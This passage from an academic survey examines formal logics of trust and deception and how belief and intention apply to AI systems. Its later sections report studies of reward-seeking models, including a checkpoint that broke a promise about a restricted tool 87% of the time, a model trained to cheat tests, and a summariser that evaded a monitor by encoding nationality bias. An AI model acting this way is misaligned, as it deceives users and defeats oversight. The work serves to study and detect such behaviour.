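A fixed margin m cannot reflect these differences. In the second row Alice overtrusts Bob considerably, yet she relies on him exactly as she should. A designer who cares about the consequences would have to include the payoffs in the requirement, as Guo and colleagues do. But their fractions are undefined here, because they divide each loss by what an ideal decision-maker gains from telling the cases apart. Alice has no information that distinguishes the cases, so this gain is zero and her loss can be stated only in dollars.

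The choice of operator also matters. Alice's disposition trust, which depends on Bob's real intentions, is 0.6. A designer who compared this value with the 60% of Bobs who share would conclude that her trust was well calibrated, even though she kept her money and lost 2 dollars per game. The belief operator gives 0.45, which shows that she trusts Bob too little.

### How people update their beliefs and delegate

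PRTL* assumes that people revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and the guards that turn beliefs into intentions assume that people act on those beliefs in a regular way. Experiments contradict parts of both assumptions.

In 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on overtrust in robots. They had a robot guide 26 volunteers, one at a time, to a room, and then staged a fire with artificial smoke and alarms. All 26 followed the robot instead of the exit signs, although half of them had seen it guide people badly minutes before. By Bayes' rule, that poor performance should have lowered their opinion of the robot. It may have done so even though they followed it, since people can rely on a robot for other reasons. Some might have assumed, for example, that a robot that appears in an emergency was built for emergencies. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence about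 reliance than about how people revise beliefs.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured beliefs directly in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. In their study, 240 American adults did three kinds of task with what appeared to be a single AI assistant, completing ten rounds of each in varying order. The assistant followed a script that made it right 30% of the time at judging whether sentences were grammatical (worse than chance), 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about pictures, so these figures don't describe a real system. In every round, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and stated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

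The participants' beliefs moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule requires. The estimate was 52% of the Bayesian step, and alternative analyses gave 47% to 49%. To calculate this step, Biswas and colleagues needed to know how firmly people held their initial beliefs, so they asked them beforehand what they would think if the AI's next answer were right and if it were wrong. Careless answers to these hypothetical questions could have lowered the estimate.

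The difference can be large. Someone who starts with a belief of 0.5, and would raise it to 2/3 after one success, should arrive at 0.83 after nine successes and one failure. If they take only half of each step, they arrive at 0.67, and will rely too little on a good system and be slow to notice a bad one.

Beliefs also carried over from one task to the next. If a participant's final belief in one task was 10 points higher (on a scale from 0 to 100), their initial belief in the next was about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues take the tasks to be unrelated and so regard this as a departure from rationality, which is too strict. A Bayesian who thinks that an assistant good at one task is likely to be good at others would carry beliefs over too, and Alice's preference functions could include such an assumption. The assumption would be wrong about this assistant, but it would not violate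 Bayes' rule.

A 10-point increase in participants' belief that the AI was accurate raised their odds of delegating by about 21%, and a 10-point increase in their self-confidence lowered those odds by about 14%. A rule that depends only on belief in the machine is therefore incomplete. Weak dependence in PRTL* comes closer because it also accounts for the person's own options.

Even a rule with both ingredients may not apply uniformly. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, in which participants estimated the probability that a defendant would be rearrested and gave a yes-or-no prediction. No fixed rule connected the two answers. This contradicts PRTL*'s true-or-false guards, under which the same beliefs and goals always lead to the same intention. The numerical guards, which make an intention more likely as a belief grows stronger, fit this behaviour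 better.

The experiment by Biswas and colleagues made learning unusually easy because participants found out whether the AI had been right even when they had answered themselves. Nobody could get stuck as Alice does when she withholds and never sees what Bob would have done. Outside the laboratory, people may never learn the correct answer. They may also get their beliefs from the AI system itself. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) call this belief offloading in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, a conceptual paper that does not measure how often it happens. If a user's opinion of a system comes from what the system says about itself, a model that updates only on the system's successes and failures will be wrong about that user.

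### Does a fitted model of the user solve the problem?

A designer could replace Bayes' rule with a rule fitted to data. The modelled user would start each task with a belief that depended partly on the previous one, update it half as much as Bayes' rule would, and delegate with a probability based on belief and self-confidence. If beliefs were rounded to, say, 20 levels, an ordinary probabilistic model checker could calculate how often this user relies on a system of known accuracy, and the loss from the resulting errors. Yu and colleagues modelled a driver's trust in much the same way.

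This corrects the speed of updating, but the belief becomes a variable with its own rule, and the belief operator of PRTL* no longer describes it. The operator is defined as a conditional probability, so the agent's observations and prior estimates always determine its value. A stronger prior would not give the same result, because it can halve the first step but the later steps then shrink too slowly. Nested beliefs, such as what the user thinks the robot believes, would also need more variables and rules.

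A fitted model describes an average user, which can hide the errors of individual users. Suppose a system succeeds 60% of the time, and half of its users are 90% sure it will succeed while the other half are 30% sure. Their average belief matches the success rate, but half the users trust the system too much and half too little. Biswas and colleagues found differences of this kind in their experiment, where initial belief was about 8 points higher for each additional point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation. The model therefore needs a distribution of users as well as a distribution of cases, and the calibration condition has to hold for each kind of user separately.

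The fitted numbers may also not apply elsewhere. They come from ten rounds per task, with immediate feedback and little at stake, and Kress-Gazit and colleagues warn that people grow less careful with a machine as they get used to it. A designer would have to fit the model to the system's intended users under realistic conditions, and measure again as their habits change.

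## Can the logics say that a machine is deceiving someone?

Suppose a delivery robot in a warehouse can see down an aisle that a worker cannot. It tells her "the path is clear", and she walks into a stack of boxes. The robot may have lied to get her out of its way, or its camera may have failed. A logic can distinguish these cases with a short formula if it has an operator for what the robot intends the worker to believe. PRTL* has no such operator, so it can express deception only indirectly.

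### Lies

Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014), in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, use a logic called BIC, after belief, intention and communication. With r for the robot and w for the worker, its operators are:

- B_r φ: the robot believes φ.
- I_r φ: the robot intends φ to be true.
- C_rw φ: the robot communicates φ to the worker, in words or otherwise.

Each operator has its own accessibility relation. Let p be "the path is clear". The robot lies to the worker about p if:

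C_rw p ∧ B_r ¬p ∧ I_r B_w p

In words, it tells her that p, believes that p is false, and intends her to believe p.

The statement need not be false. If the robot wrongly thinks that the aisle is blocked and says "clear" to send her into the boxes, it is lying even though the statement is true. She doesn't have to believe the statement either. *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (Heidenreich, 2016) checked definitions in modal logic against conditions that most philosophers accept. Only this definition of lying, from an earlier paper by Sakama and colleagues, met them all.

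The intention clause excludes jokes, but not everyone accepts it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) lists "whether lying is always a form of deceiving" among the questions a definition must settle. Sakama's *Logical Definitions of Lying* (2011) formalises and compares twelve definitions from the philosophical literature.

Sometimes a speaker cannot hope to be believed. Sakama and colleagues borrow the philosopher James Mahon's example of a crime boss who knows that one of his men is an FBI agent. The boss tells the agent that there are no informants in the organisation. The agent knows this is false, so the boss can only intend him to believe that the boss believes it. For such lies, the last clause becomes I_r B_w B_r p. A robot under inspection could lie in the same way. If it says "the path is clear" to an inspector who can see the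 boxes, it may intend her to conclude that its camera cannot detect them.

### Bullshit, misleading truths and silence

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for statements made without concern for whether they are true. An example is a financial consultant, paid by the hour, who recommends shares without knowing whether they are a good investment. The formula in BIC is:

C_rw p ∧ ¬B_r p ∧ ¬B_r ¬p

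The consultant does not care whether the client believes the advice, but a salesperson on commission who praises a product he knows nothing about wants the customer to believe him. Sakama and colleagues call the salesperson's case intentional bullshit, and its definition adds the clause I_r B_w p.

These formulas express a lack of belief, which is not the same as indifference. A robot satisfies the bullshit formula if it looks carefully, remains unsure and offers its best guess, even though it is not indifferent. A robot that always replies "clear" is indifferent to what it sees, but it does not satisfy the formula when it happens to believe that the path is clear. Detecting its indifference requires comparing what it says in different states.

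A speaker can also mislead with the truth. Barber (2019), in *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty*, describes "merely misleading" as trying to deceive someone without saying anything literally false. Suppose that the aisle is clear but has oil on the floor, and let s be "the path is safe". The robot says that the path is clear so that the worker will think it is safe. Heidenreich gives a formula by Sakama and colleagues for this, which they first proposed as a definition of deception and Sakama later relabelled as one of half-truths. It has three parts:

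- C_rw p ∧ B_r p ∧ I_r B_w p: the robot sincerely tells her that the path is clear.
- B_r ¬s ∧ I_r B_w s: it believes that the path is unsafe and intends her to believe that it is safe.
- B_r ¬B_w ¬s ∧ B_r B_w (p ∧ ¬B_w ¬s → s): it thinks that she does not already believe the path is unsafe, and that she will therefore infer from "clear" that it is safe.

Withholding information replaces the statement with a silence. The robot does not tell the worker that the aisle is blocked, but believes that it is and intends her to believe that it is clear:

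¬C_rw ¬p ∧ B_r ¬p ∧ I_r B_w p

An AI system can keep a secret without satisfying the formula for deception. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) imagine a system with a mechanism that suppresses the home addresses of public figures. This system satisfies the formula only if it also intends someone to believe a wrong address.

In BIC, however, every lie satisfies the withholding formula, because nobody can communicate both p and ¬p. To count silences separately from lies, a designer has to add ¬C_rw p. *Beyond the Spell* (Icard and Fervari, 2024) also distinguishes withholding from hiding, but the formula does not. Hiding requires an action, such as parking in front of the boxes so that the worker cannot see them.

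The table applies the clauses to the example. The aisle is blocked in the cases of the lie, the mistake, indifference and silence. The indifferent robot gives a stock reply without looking.

| Case | φ | Says φ | Believes φ | Believes ¬φ | Intends her to believe φ | φ is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | clear | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Honest mistake | clear | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
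| Misleading truth | clear | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Misleading truth | safe | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Indifference | clear | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Silence | clear | no | no | yes | yes | no |

Sakama and colleagues prove that whenever a speaker says φ and intends the hearer to believe it, the statement is sincere, a lie or intentional bullshit. The misleading robot's statement is sincere, so proving that a robot never lies does not rule out this kind of deception. It does not rule out deception by silence either.

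The theorem also leaves a gap. A robot might say "clear" while believing the opposite, only because that is the quickest way to end the conversation. It may foresee that the worker will believe the statement but not intend her to. The statement is then neither sincere nor a lie nor bullshit, although she is in as much danger as if the robot had lied.

### Successful deception

Lying depends only on the speaker, whereas deceiving someone requires success. Barry O'Neill's definition, one of those that Heidenreich reviews, adds the worker's belief to the robot's belief and intention:

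B_r ¬p ∧ I_r B_w p ∧ B_w p

Heidenreich objects that this leaves out any evidence provided by the deceiver. The worker might believe p only because a colleague told her, in which case the robot has not deceived her. Georg Meggle's definition requires the robot to communicate some message m and includes the clause C_rw m → B_w p. But the arrow is the ordinary "if … then" of logic, so the clause is true whenever she believes p, even if only because her colleague told her.

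Neither formula requires p to be false. Under either one, a robot that wrongly thinks the aisle is blocked and convinces the worker that it is clear has deceived her, even though her belief is true. Williams and colleagues report the standard view that deception means intentionally causing someone to form a *false* belief. To match that view, each formula also needs the clause ¬p.

*The Many Faces of Deception* (Sakama and Caminada, 2010) uses a logic of action to express the missing cause, and defines deception both by acting and by failing to act. In this logic, the formula E_r B_w p means that the robot brings it about that the worker believes p. The formula states the causal link, but a model checker still needs a rule for when the formula is true. Heidenreich found no definition of deception in modal logic that met every condition.

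### How a lie changes the hearer's beliefs

One way to represent the cause is to compare the worker's beliefs before and after the robot speaks. Van Ditmarsch (2011), in *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*, treats an announcement as an operation that changes the model. The speaker's beliefs determine what kind of announcement it is:

| Announcement that p | Condition |
|---|---|
| Truthful | B_r p |
| Lying | B_r ¬p |
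| Bluffing | ¬B_r p ∧ ¬B_r ¬p |

A robot makes an honest mistake when it announces p, believing it, but p is false (¬p ∧ B_r p). Van Ditmarsch deliberately leaves out the speaker's intention, so the robot that only wants to end the conversation counts as lying.

Suppose there are two possible states, "clear" and "blocked", and the actual state is "blocked". The robot can tell them apart and the worker cannot. Logicians usually model a public announcement by deleting every state in which it is false, but if the announcement is a lie, this would delete the actual state. Van Ditmarsch therefore deletes links instead of states. When the robot says p, the model drops the worker's links to states in which the robot does not believe p, so the worker no longer considers those states possible. The robot's own links do not change.

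| In the actual state | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The robot considers possible | blocked | blocked |
| The worker considers possible | clear, blocked | clear |

The worker now believes that the path is clear and that the robot believes so too, but the robot still believes that the path is blocked. The same links disappear whether the robot lies, bluffs or tells the truth, because the worker takes every announcement to be truthful.

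Once she finds the boxes, she can identify the lie only if she knows what the robot knew. She can conclude that it lied if she knows that its camera never fails, but if the camera might have failed, she can't tell a lie from a mistake.

With an operator for "after the robot lies that p", successful lying becomes:

¬p ∧ B_r ¬p ∧ ¬B_w p ∧ [r lies that p] B_w p

This excludes the worker whose colleague had convinced her earlier, because she already believed p. It also excludes a robot that keeps her from giving up a false belief.

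### When the hearer already disbelieves it

Suppose the worker saw a colleague stack boxes in the aisle, so "blocked" is the only state she considers possible. When the robot says "clear", the rule deletes her only link. Van Ditmarsch describes three kinds of hearer:

| Hearer | What she believes afterwards |
|---|---|
| Accepts every message | everything, including contradictions, because no state is accessible |
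| Sceptical | that the aisle is blocked, as before |
| Revises her beliefs | that the path is clear |

The sceptical worker may still change her mind about the robot, for example by concluding that it is honestly mistaken. A model of the worker who revises her beliefs must rank states by plausibility. She believes whatever is true in the most plausible states she cannot rule out, and the announcement makes "clear" more plausible than "blocked". "Blocked" remains in the model, so she can return to it when she sees the boxes.

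All three hearers either accept the message completely or reject it. In PRTL*, where beliefs change by Bayes' rule, the worker can partly believe it. Suppose she thinks the robot always says "clear" when the aisle is clear, and says it 10% of the time when the aisle is blocked.

| Her belief in "clear" before | Her belief after the robot says "clear" |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.98 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0 |

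A worker who starts at 0.01 becomes nine times as confident but still stays out of the aisle. If she is certain that the aisle is blocked and that the robot is never wrong, the message leaves her with no belief at all. This case corresponds to that of the hearer who believes everything.

### What a verifier could ask

Whether the robot is lying depends only on the current state and the states accessible from it. A verifier can therefore put the definition of a lie after EF, which means "in some reachable state". Related questions need fewer or different operators. In the table, "says p" is an atomic proposition that is true when the robot has just said that the path is clear.

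| Question | Formula | Operators besides time |
|---|---|---|
| Can the robot ever lie? | EF (C_rw p ∧ B_r ¬p ∧ I_r B_w p) | communication, belief, intention |
| Can it say p when its data rule p out? | EF (says p ∧ K_r ¬p) | knowledge |
| Can the worker believe p falsely just after it says p? | EF (says p ∧ ¬p ∧ B_w p) | belief |
| Does she always stop believing a falsehood? | AG (¬p ∧ B_w p → AF ¬(¬p ∧ B_w p)) | belief |
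| Is the robot able to bring about such a belief? | ⟪r⟫F (¬p ∧ B_w p) | strategies, belief |

The knowledge formula is the easiest to check, because MCMAS can compute what the robot knows from its local states. Because of logical omniscience, the formula may wrongly flag a robot that merely failed to combine two readings. It also misses lies based on a mistaken belief or on weak evidence.

The model checker AJPF can check that a robot running a BDI program never lies by looking up the robot's stored beliefs and intentions. This works only if the program stores an intention about the worker's beliefs. A robot whose plan reads "say 'clear', then cross the junction" stores no such intention, even if its programmer wrote the plan to mislead people.

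Checking for misleading truths also requires the model to specify the robot's beliefs about how the worker reasons, including what the robot expects her to infer from "clear".

### Why PRTL* can only approximate the intention clause

PRTL* can express that the robot has said "clear" and is at least 90% sure that the aisle is blocked. But it cannot express I_r B_w p (r intends that w believe p), because its intentions are rules for choosing actions and are not about any proposition. A modeller could label one of these rules "mislead", but the model checker's output would then only reproduce that label.

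A guard, the formula that determines when an agent adopts an intention, can do more. Suppose the robot adopts the intention to say "clear" about a blocked aisle only if this guard is true:

B_r≥0.9 [blocked] ∧ B_r≥0.8 [CT_w,r≥0.9 [X correct report]]

The robot must be at least 90% sure that the aisle is blocked. It must also be at least 80% sure that the worker's competence trust, which is trust in the robot's ability to report correctly, is 0.9 or more. It therefore says what it thinks is false only to people it thinks trust its ability. Disposition trust would fit better, since being believed also depends on seeming honest, but it would make the guard circular, as it did for Bob in the trust game.

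The guard makes the robot's false statements depend on whether it expects people to believe them. This describes a selective liar, but not a robot that lies to everyone, hoping to be believed. The guard can also fit a robot with no interest in anyone's beliefs. Suppose the designers programmed a robot to stay silent around people who distrust it and to say "clear" to everyone else, whether or not the aisle is blocked. This robot would also say "clear" about blocked aisles only to people who trust it. A verifier could distinguish the two robots by checking their behavior at clear aisles, where the selective liar has no reason to stay silent around distrustful people. However, a guard specifies when the robot speaks, and the definition of a lie also requires a purpose.

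### Definitions without intention

Another response is to drop the intention clause. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, define deception by its effects, as biologists do when they study animal signals. In their definition, a signal is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

- The receiver's action brings the sender an actual or potential benefit.
- The action is reasonable given what the receiver believes.
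- The receiver's belief does not match the sender's own belief.

The last condition still assumes that the sender has beliefs. Elsewhere, *AI Deception* requires a *false* belief instead, which makes the definition purely functional. The table compares that version with the intention-based definitions. The robot benefits by having the junction to itself.

| Case | Intention-based verdict | Functional verdict |
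|---|---|---|
| The robot lies, and the worker believes it and leaves | deception | deception |
| It lies, but she sees the boxes and stays | a lie that failed | no deception |
| It lies to calm a frightened worker and gains nothing | deception | no deception |
| It says "clear" so that she thinks an oily aisle is safe, and she leaves | deception | deception |
| Its camera fails, and she leaves because of the mistake | honest mistake | deception |
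| It learned in training that saying "clear" frees the junction, and has no belief about the aisle | bullshit | deception |

The functional definition's strength is that it covers the last case, in which training may have produced a message that reliably misleads people to the robot's advantage, without any stored intention for a verifier to find. Williams and colleagues discuss a similar proposal to count a model as deceptive if it keeps giving misleading answers when users predictably misunderstand them. An experimenter can test for this by changing the message and observing what people believe and do.

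The definition's most obvious error is counting the camera failure as deception. *AI Deception* tries to exclude such accidents by requiring a pattern in which the signal becomes more likely when it benefits the sender, recurs in similar situations, and measurably affects what the receiver believes and does. By this standard, a model that invents a reference once and happens to please the user is not deceiving anyone.

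A probabilistic model checker can test part of the pattern. It can calculate how often the robot says "clear" about a blocked aisle when it is waiting for the junction and when it is not. If the figures are 30% and 2%, the robot is more likely to make the false statement when it benefits from it. The functional definition therefore suits PRTL* better than the intention-based one. PRTL* can express that the worker is at least 90% sure of something false, and a modeller can represent the benefit as an atomic proposition.

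Intention-based definitions work better for the lie that failed. The worker came to no harm, but the designer needs to know about the attempt because the next one may succeed. They also separate faults that need different remedies, since replacing a robot's camera will not stop it from lying. Williams and colleagues point out that attempts to detect deception from a model's internal states presuppose a definition that depends on those states, not only on the model's behaviour or its effect on users.

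Training could also affect what the robot believes. Suppose it rewards the robot for getting the junction to itself, and this makes the robot's vision too optimistic, so that it tends to believe a blocked aisle is clear just when it is waiting for the worker to leave. On an intention-based definition, each statement that the aisle is clear is an honest mistake, although the robot misleads people as regularly as a liar would. The purely functional definition counts this as deception, but the three published conditions do not, because the worker and the robot believe the same thing.

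The functional approach can also define "receiver" too broadly. *AI Deception* describes an agent in a boat-racing game that exploited the scoring rules, and treats the reward function as the receiver of a signal. But a reward function can't be deceived, because it has no beliefs.

In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) tried to measure intention through behaviour. They asked 16 language models whether one person could reach another through a chain of contacts. Their "deceptive intention" score compares a model's success when the chain is complete with its success on equally hard questions where a link is missing. Their "deceptive behavior" score is the probability that the model answers a long question wrongly but a simpler question about the same chain correctly. They take high values of both scores as strong evidence of deception, but consider neither score sufficient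 alone. For most models, both scores rose as the questions became harder.

But a model could score high on both measures without deceiving anyone, by treating the chain as complete whenever a question is too long to work through. It would do better when the chain is complete, and it could still identify the missing link when asked a shorter question. Wu and colleagues infer intention from a consistent preference for one kind of answer, but the definition of a lie requires an intention about what someone else will believe.

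## Do belief and intention operators apply to a language model?

The definitions of lying refer to what the machine believes. If a robot runs a BDI program, an engineer can look up its beliefs in a list, but a language model has no such list. It is a neural network that uses billions of fixed numbers, called weights, to turn the text it has received into a probability for every possible next word. None of these weights is labelled "the path is clear". If such a network controls the warehouse robot, the formula B_r (the path is clear) is neither true nor false of the robot until somebody grounds the formula, which means stating which facts about the network would make it true.

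The definition of knowledge in interpreted systems is easy to apply to the robot. Its weights stay the same while it is in use, so its local state is the text in its context window, which is all the text the network can use at one time. The robot knows that the aisle is blocked if the aisle is blocked in every modelled situation that would have given it the same text. But this definition covers only the information that has reached the network. If the text includes a camera report of boxes, the robot counts as knowing about the boxes even if it overlooks the report and answers every question about the aisle wrongly. The text alone does not determine what the robot believes or intends, because beliefs can be false and intentions have an aim.

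### What could make a belief formula true?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's answer is the intentional stance, which means ascribing to a system whatever beliefs and goals best predict its behaviour. In one of his examples, a programmer complained that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark helped to predict the program's moves, although its code contained no such rule. On this view, the robot believes that the aisle is blocked if that assumption predicts its words and movements better than the alternatives do.

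The main difficulty is that different combinations of beliefs and goals can predict the same behaviour. A robot that says "clear" about a blocked aisle might believe that the aisle is blocked and want the worker gone, or believe that it is clear and want to help. Further observations may not show which is true. Developers often train language models with a grader, an automated process that scores the model's outputs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) points out that a model that pursues high scores from the grader and one that pursues what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

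Researchers who study the inside of networks look for a representation instead. Williams and colleagues describe a representation as an internal component whose function is to encode information about something external and so drive appropriate behaviour. They distinguish its vehicle, such as a pattern of activity in the network, from its content, what the pattern is about. For the robot to believe that the aisle is blocked, some pattern would need to have that content and guide what the robot says and does. Experimenters can test the pattern's role by altering it and observing the output.

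A representation's content is harder to establish. Philosophers disagree about what makes a representation stand for cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. A pattern that appears whenever the aisle is blocked might mean "blocked", but it might also mean "the text mentions boxes". Researchers also have no agreed way to divide a network into representations. One common tool, the sparse autoencoder, yields more or fewer representations depending on the experimenter's settings. Williams and colleagues doubt that a single correct division exists, and think the best one depends on what the researcher wants to explain. If so, a verifier has to state which division a belief formula refers to.

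Others avoid mental terms. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) cites Murray Shanahan's warning against applying words such as "believes", "knows" and "intends" to AI systems. It also mentions a definition of lying for language models that leaves out intention because its inventors found the concept unclear for such systems. A verifier who takes this approach checks only outward events, for example with the formula G ¬(says clear ∧ blocked). Checking the formula requires no theory of the network, but the formula does not distinguish a lying robot from one with a broken camera. It also does not help predict what the robot will do in situations the verifier did not model, and such prediction is one of the main reasons for wanting to know the robot's aims.

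### Intention as a reason for acting

Ward and colleagues argue that BDI logics do not suit machine-learning systems, because they usually treat intention as primitive and do not combine easily with statistical learning. They instead define intention by what would change the agent's choice. An agent that does *a* intends to cause an outcome if guaranteeing the same outcome under some other action *a′* would make *a′* just as good for the agent. For example, Alice intends to make her plants grow by watering them, because she would no longer want to water them if they were certain to grow anyway.

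The table applies this test to three cases from earlier sections and to an example from Ward and colleagues, in which Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process.

| Action | Outcome | If the outcome were certain without the action | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob burns down his garage | he gets the insurance money | he would not want the fire | yes |
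| Bob burns down his garage | Alice's car is destroyed | he would still want the fire | no |
| A patient has a tooth filled | she feels pain | she would still want the filling | no |
| The robot says "clear" so that the worker will leave | she believes that the path is clear | silence would serve it equally well | yes |
| The robot says "clear" only to end the conversation | she believes that the path is clear | it would still want to say "clear" | no |

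The definition handles the side-effect problem without appealing to a case in which the filling is painless, and it gives the right result even for a patient who never doubts that fillings hurt. It also gives a meaning to the clause I_r B_w p (the robot intends the worker to believe p), which PRTL* cannot express.

Ward and colleagues make the definition exact with structural causal influence models. Such a model is a graph of chance events, decisions and utilities, with a function that determines each chance event and utility from the variables that influence it. Guaranteeing an outcome means replacing one of these functions. An agent can intend an outcome only if the graph has a path from its decision to the outcome and another from the outcome to its utility. The sunrise that counted as intended under Cohen and Levesque's simplified definition fails this condition because nobody's decision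 influences it.

Two complications require a longer definition. The first is that an agent may have several reasons for one action. Alice might donate to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to save tax, when no single reason would be enough. The full definition therefore guarantees a *set* of outcomes and requires that no smaller set would be enough, so receiving the charity's newsletter does not count as one of her aims. The second is that an intended outcome can happen by luck, so the definition also specifies the circumstances in which the agent intends it. For example, a spy sends false signals to steer enemy submarines into minefields. If a signal fails to arrive and a submarine enters a minefield by chance, the spy did not intentionally cause that.

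The graph normally represents the world as the agent sees it. Ward and colleagues give the example of Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian. The pedestrian is his uncle, but Louis did not intend this death, because in his model of the world the pedestrian and his uncle are different people. The definition therefore explains intention in terms of beliefs and utilities, so applying it to a neural network requires an account of what those are in the network.

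Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, which they use to infer the intentions of language models and reinforcement-learning agents (agents trained by reward). An experimenter changes the environment so that the outcome is certain, then observes whether the agent acts differently. For the warehouse robot, the experimenter could have a colleague convince the worker beforehand that the path is clear, and tell the robot that this has happened. If speaking takes any effort, a robot that spoke only to create that belief should now stay silent.

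Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the agent is robustly optimal (it still makes the best choice after such changes) and adapts its behaviour only to gain utility. These are strong assumptions for a language model. A change of wording can alter its answers even when it has no utility to gain, and it may disbelieve what the experimenter says about the colleague. The definition also covers only a single decision, although that decision may be the choice of a complete policy.

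### An intention score for probabilistic agents

Cano Córdoba's measures need neither the agent's beliefs nor its utilities. They apply to agents in Markov decision processes, which are models where the agent's action in each state determines the probabilities of the next state. A probabilistic model checker calculates the highest and lowest probability that any policy could give to an event. The difference between the two is the agent's agency over the event. The intention quotient locates the agent's actual policy within this range:

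intention quotient = (P_actual − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

Suppose the worker comes to believe a falsehood about the aisle with probability 0.05 under the most careful policy and 0.85 under the most misleading one. If the probability under the robot's policy is 0.77, its agency is 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80 and its intention quotient is (0.77 − 0.05)/0.80 = 0.9. Both figures are high, which is evidence that the robot is trying to mislead her. Cano Córdoba proposes using these measures after an autonomous system has caused harm, to help determine who is responsible, and generates variations of the incident to obtain more evidence.

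A robot with a high quotient acts almost as it would if it wanted the event, but it may not want it. Suppose Bob's fire was certain to destroy Alice's car, and the car would have survived if he had not lit the fire. His quotient for destroying the car is then 1, even though he did not care whether it was destroyed. The robot that says "clear" only to end conversations could also score 0.9. Varying the circumstances, for instance by offering the robot another way to end the conversation, might distinguish wanting an event from causing it without wanting it.

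### Whom does the model side with?

Højmark and colleagues, of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed a model's beliefs instead of its environment. They tested whether reinforcement learning turns language models into reward-seekers, models that base their behaviour on what they believe the grader rewards. The test created a conflict between the grader's wishes and somebody else's.

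They made two copies of the same model and fine-tuned them, which means training them further, on synthetic documents such as news articles and textbooks. One copy's documents described graders that reward list comprehensions (a compact way of writing loops in Python) and users who prefer ordinary for-loops. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Both copies then wrote code. In a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues define the grader gap for a feature *f*, such as list comprehensions, as:

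rate of *f* when the grader prefers *f* and the users do not − rate of *f* when the users prefer *f* and the grader does not

The gap is positive if the grader's supposed preference has more influence than the users', and negative if it has less. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have worked less well, because models often recognise such a statement as a test. In one transcript, a model avoided the grader's stated preference because it took the preference for a trap.

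The main subjects were checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap, averaged over three features of coding style and 14 evaluations, tended to grow during training. The gap changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two parties other than the grader, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

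In another experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could not complete its task without that tool. Each copy's documents described either a grader that rewards completing tasks and a leadership that wants honesty, or the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
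|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty thus depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. In PRTL* terms, it acts roughly as if its guard for breaking the promise were "the grader rewards completion".

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose tendencies they knew. They trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps always favoured the party each version had learned to please. In a version that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests, the grader gap for list comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original model.

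None of this reveals the model's final goal. A model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or seek it to avoid modification or gain influence later. Højmark and colleagues' definition deliberately covers both cases, which look the same while a grader is present. Ward and colleagues' test suggests a way to tell them apart, by checking whether the model would still try to please the grader if it were certain that nobody would ever modify it. The experimenter would first have to make the model certain of this, and then rule out other reasons for pleasing the grader, such as a wish for influence.

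The results apply to particular tasks and to checkpoints that OpenAI never released in that form. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given range of inputs, since the same model may think about graders when writing code but not in ordinary conversation. The gap is the difference between two influences, so a model that responded strongly but equally to the grader and the users would score zero. Fine-tuning can also change more than the intended belief. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break its promise much less often, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general. Comparing two copies fine-tuned on matched documents removes much of this effect, but the interpretation still assumes that the documents changed what the model believes.

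### Why known cases of deception are scarce

Any method for detecting beliefs or intentions needs testing on cases where the answer is already known. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack such cases for strategic deception, which it defines as systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. It finds that researchers cannot confidently label existing examples as deceptive or honest because the model's beliefs or intentions remain in doubt.

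Some apparent deception may be only a trained reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play has misled its owner, but it may just have learned that whining opens the door. Smith and colleagues suggest observing what the dog does when its owner is plainly sceptical. If it keeps whining, it is probably not reasoning about the owner's beliefs. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice need not intend Alice to believe anything.

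A harder case is a model that learned to summarise loan applications for a second model, which made the decisions. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not catch. This could be a plan to conceal information or just a habit of describing some people more harshly. Smith and colleagues expect it is a habit, because the training was so narrow, but say settling the question would take further investigation.

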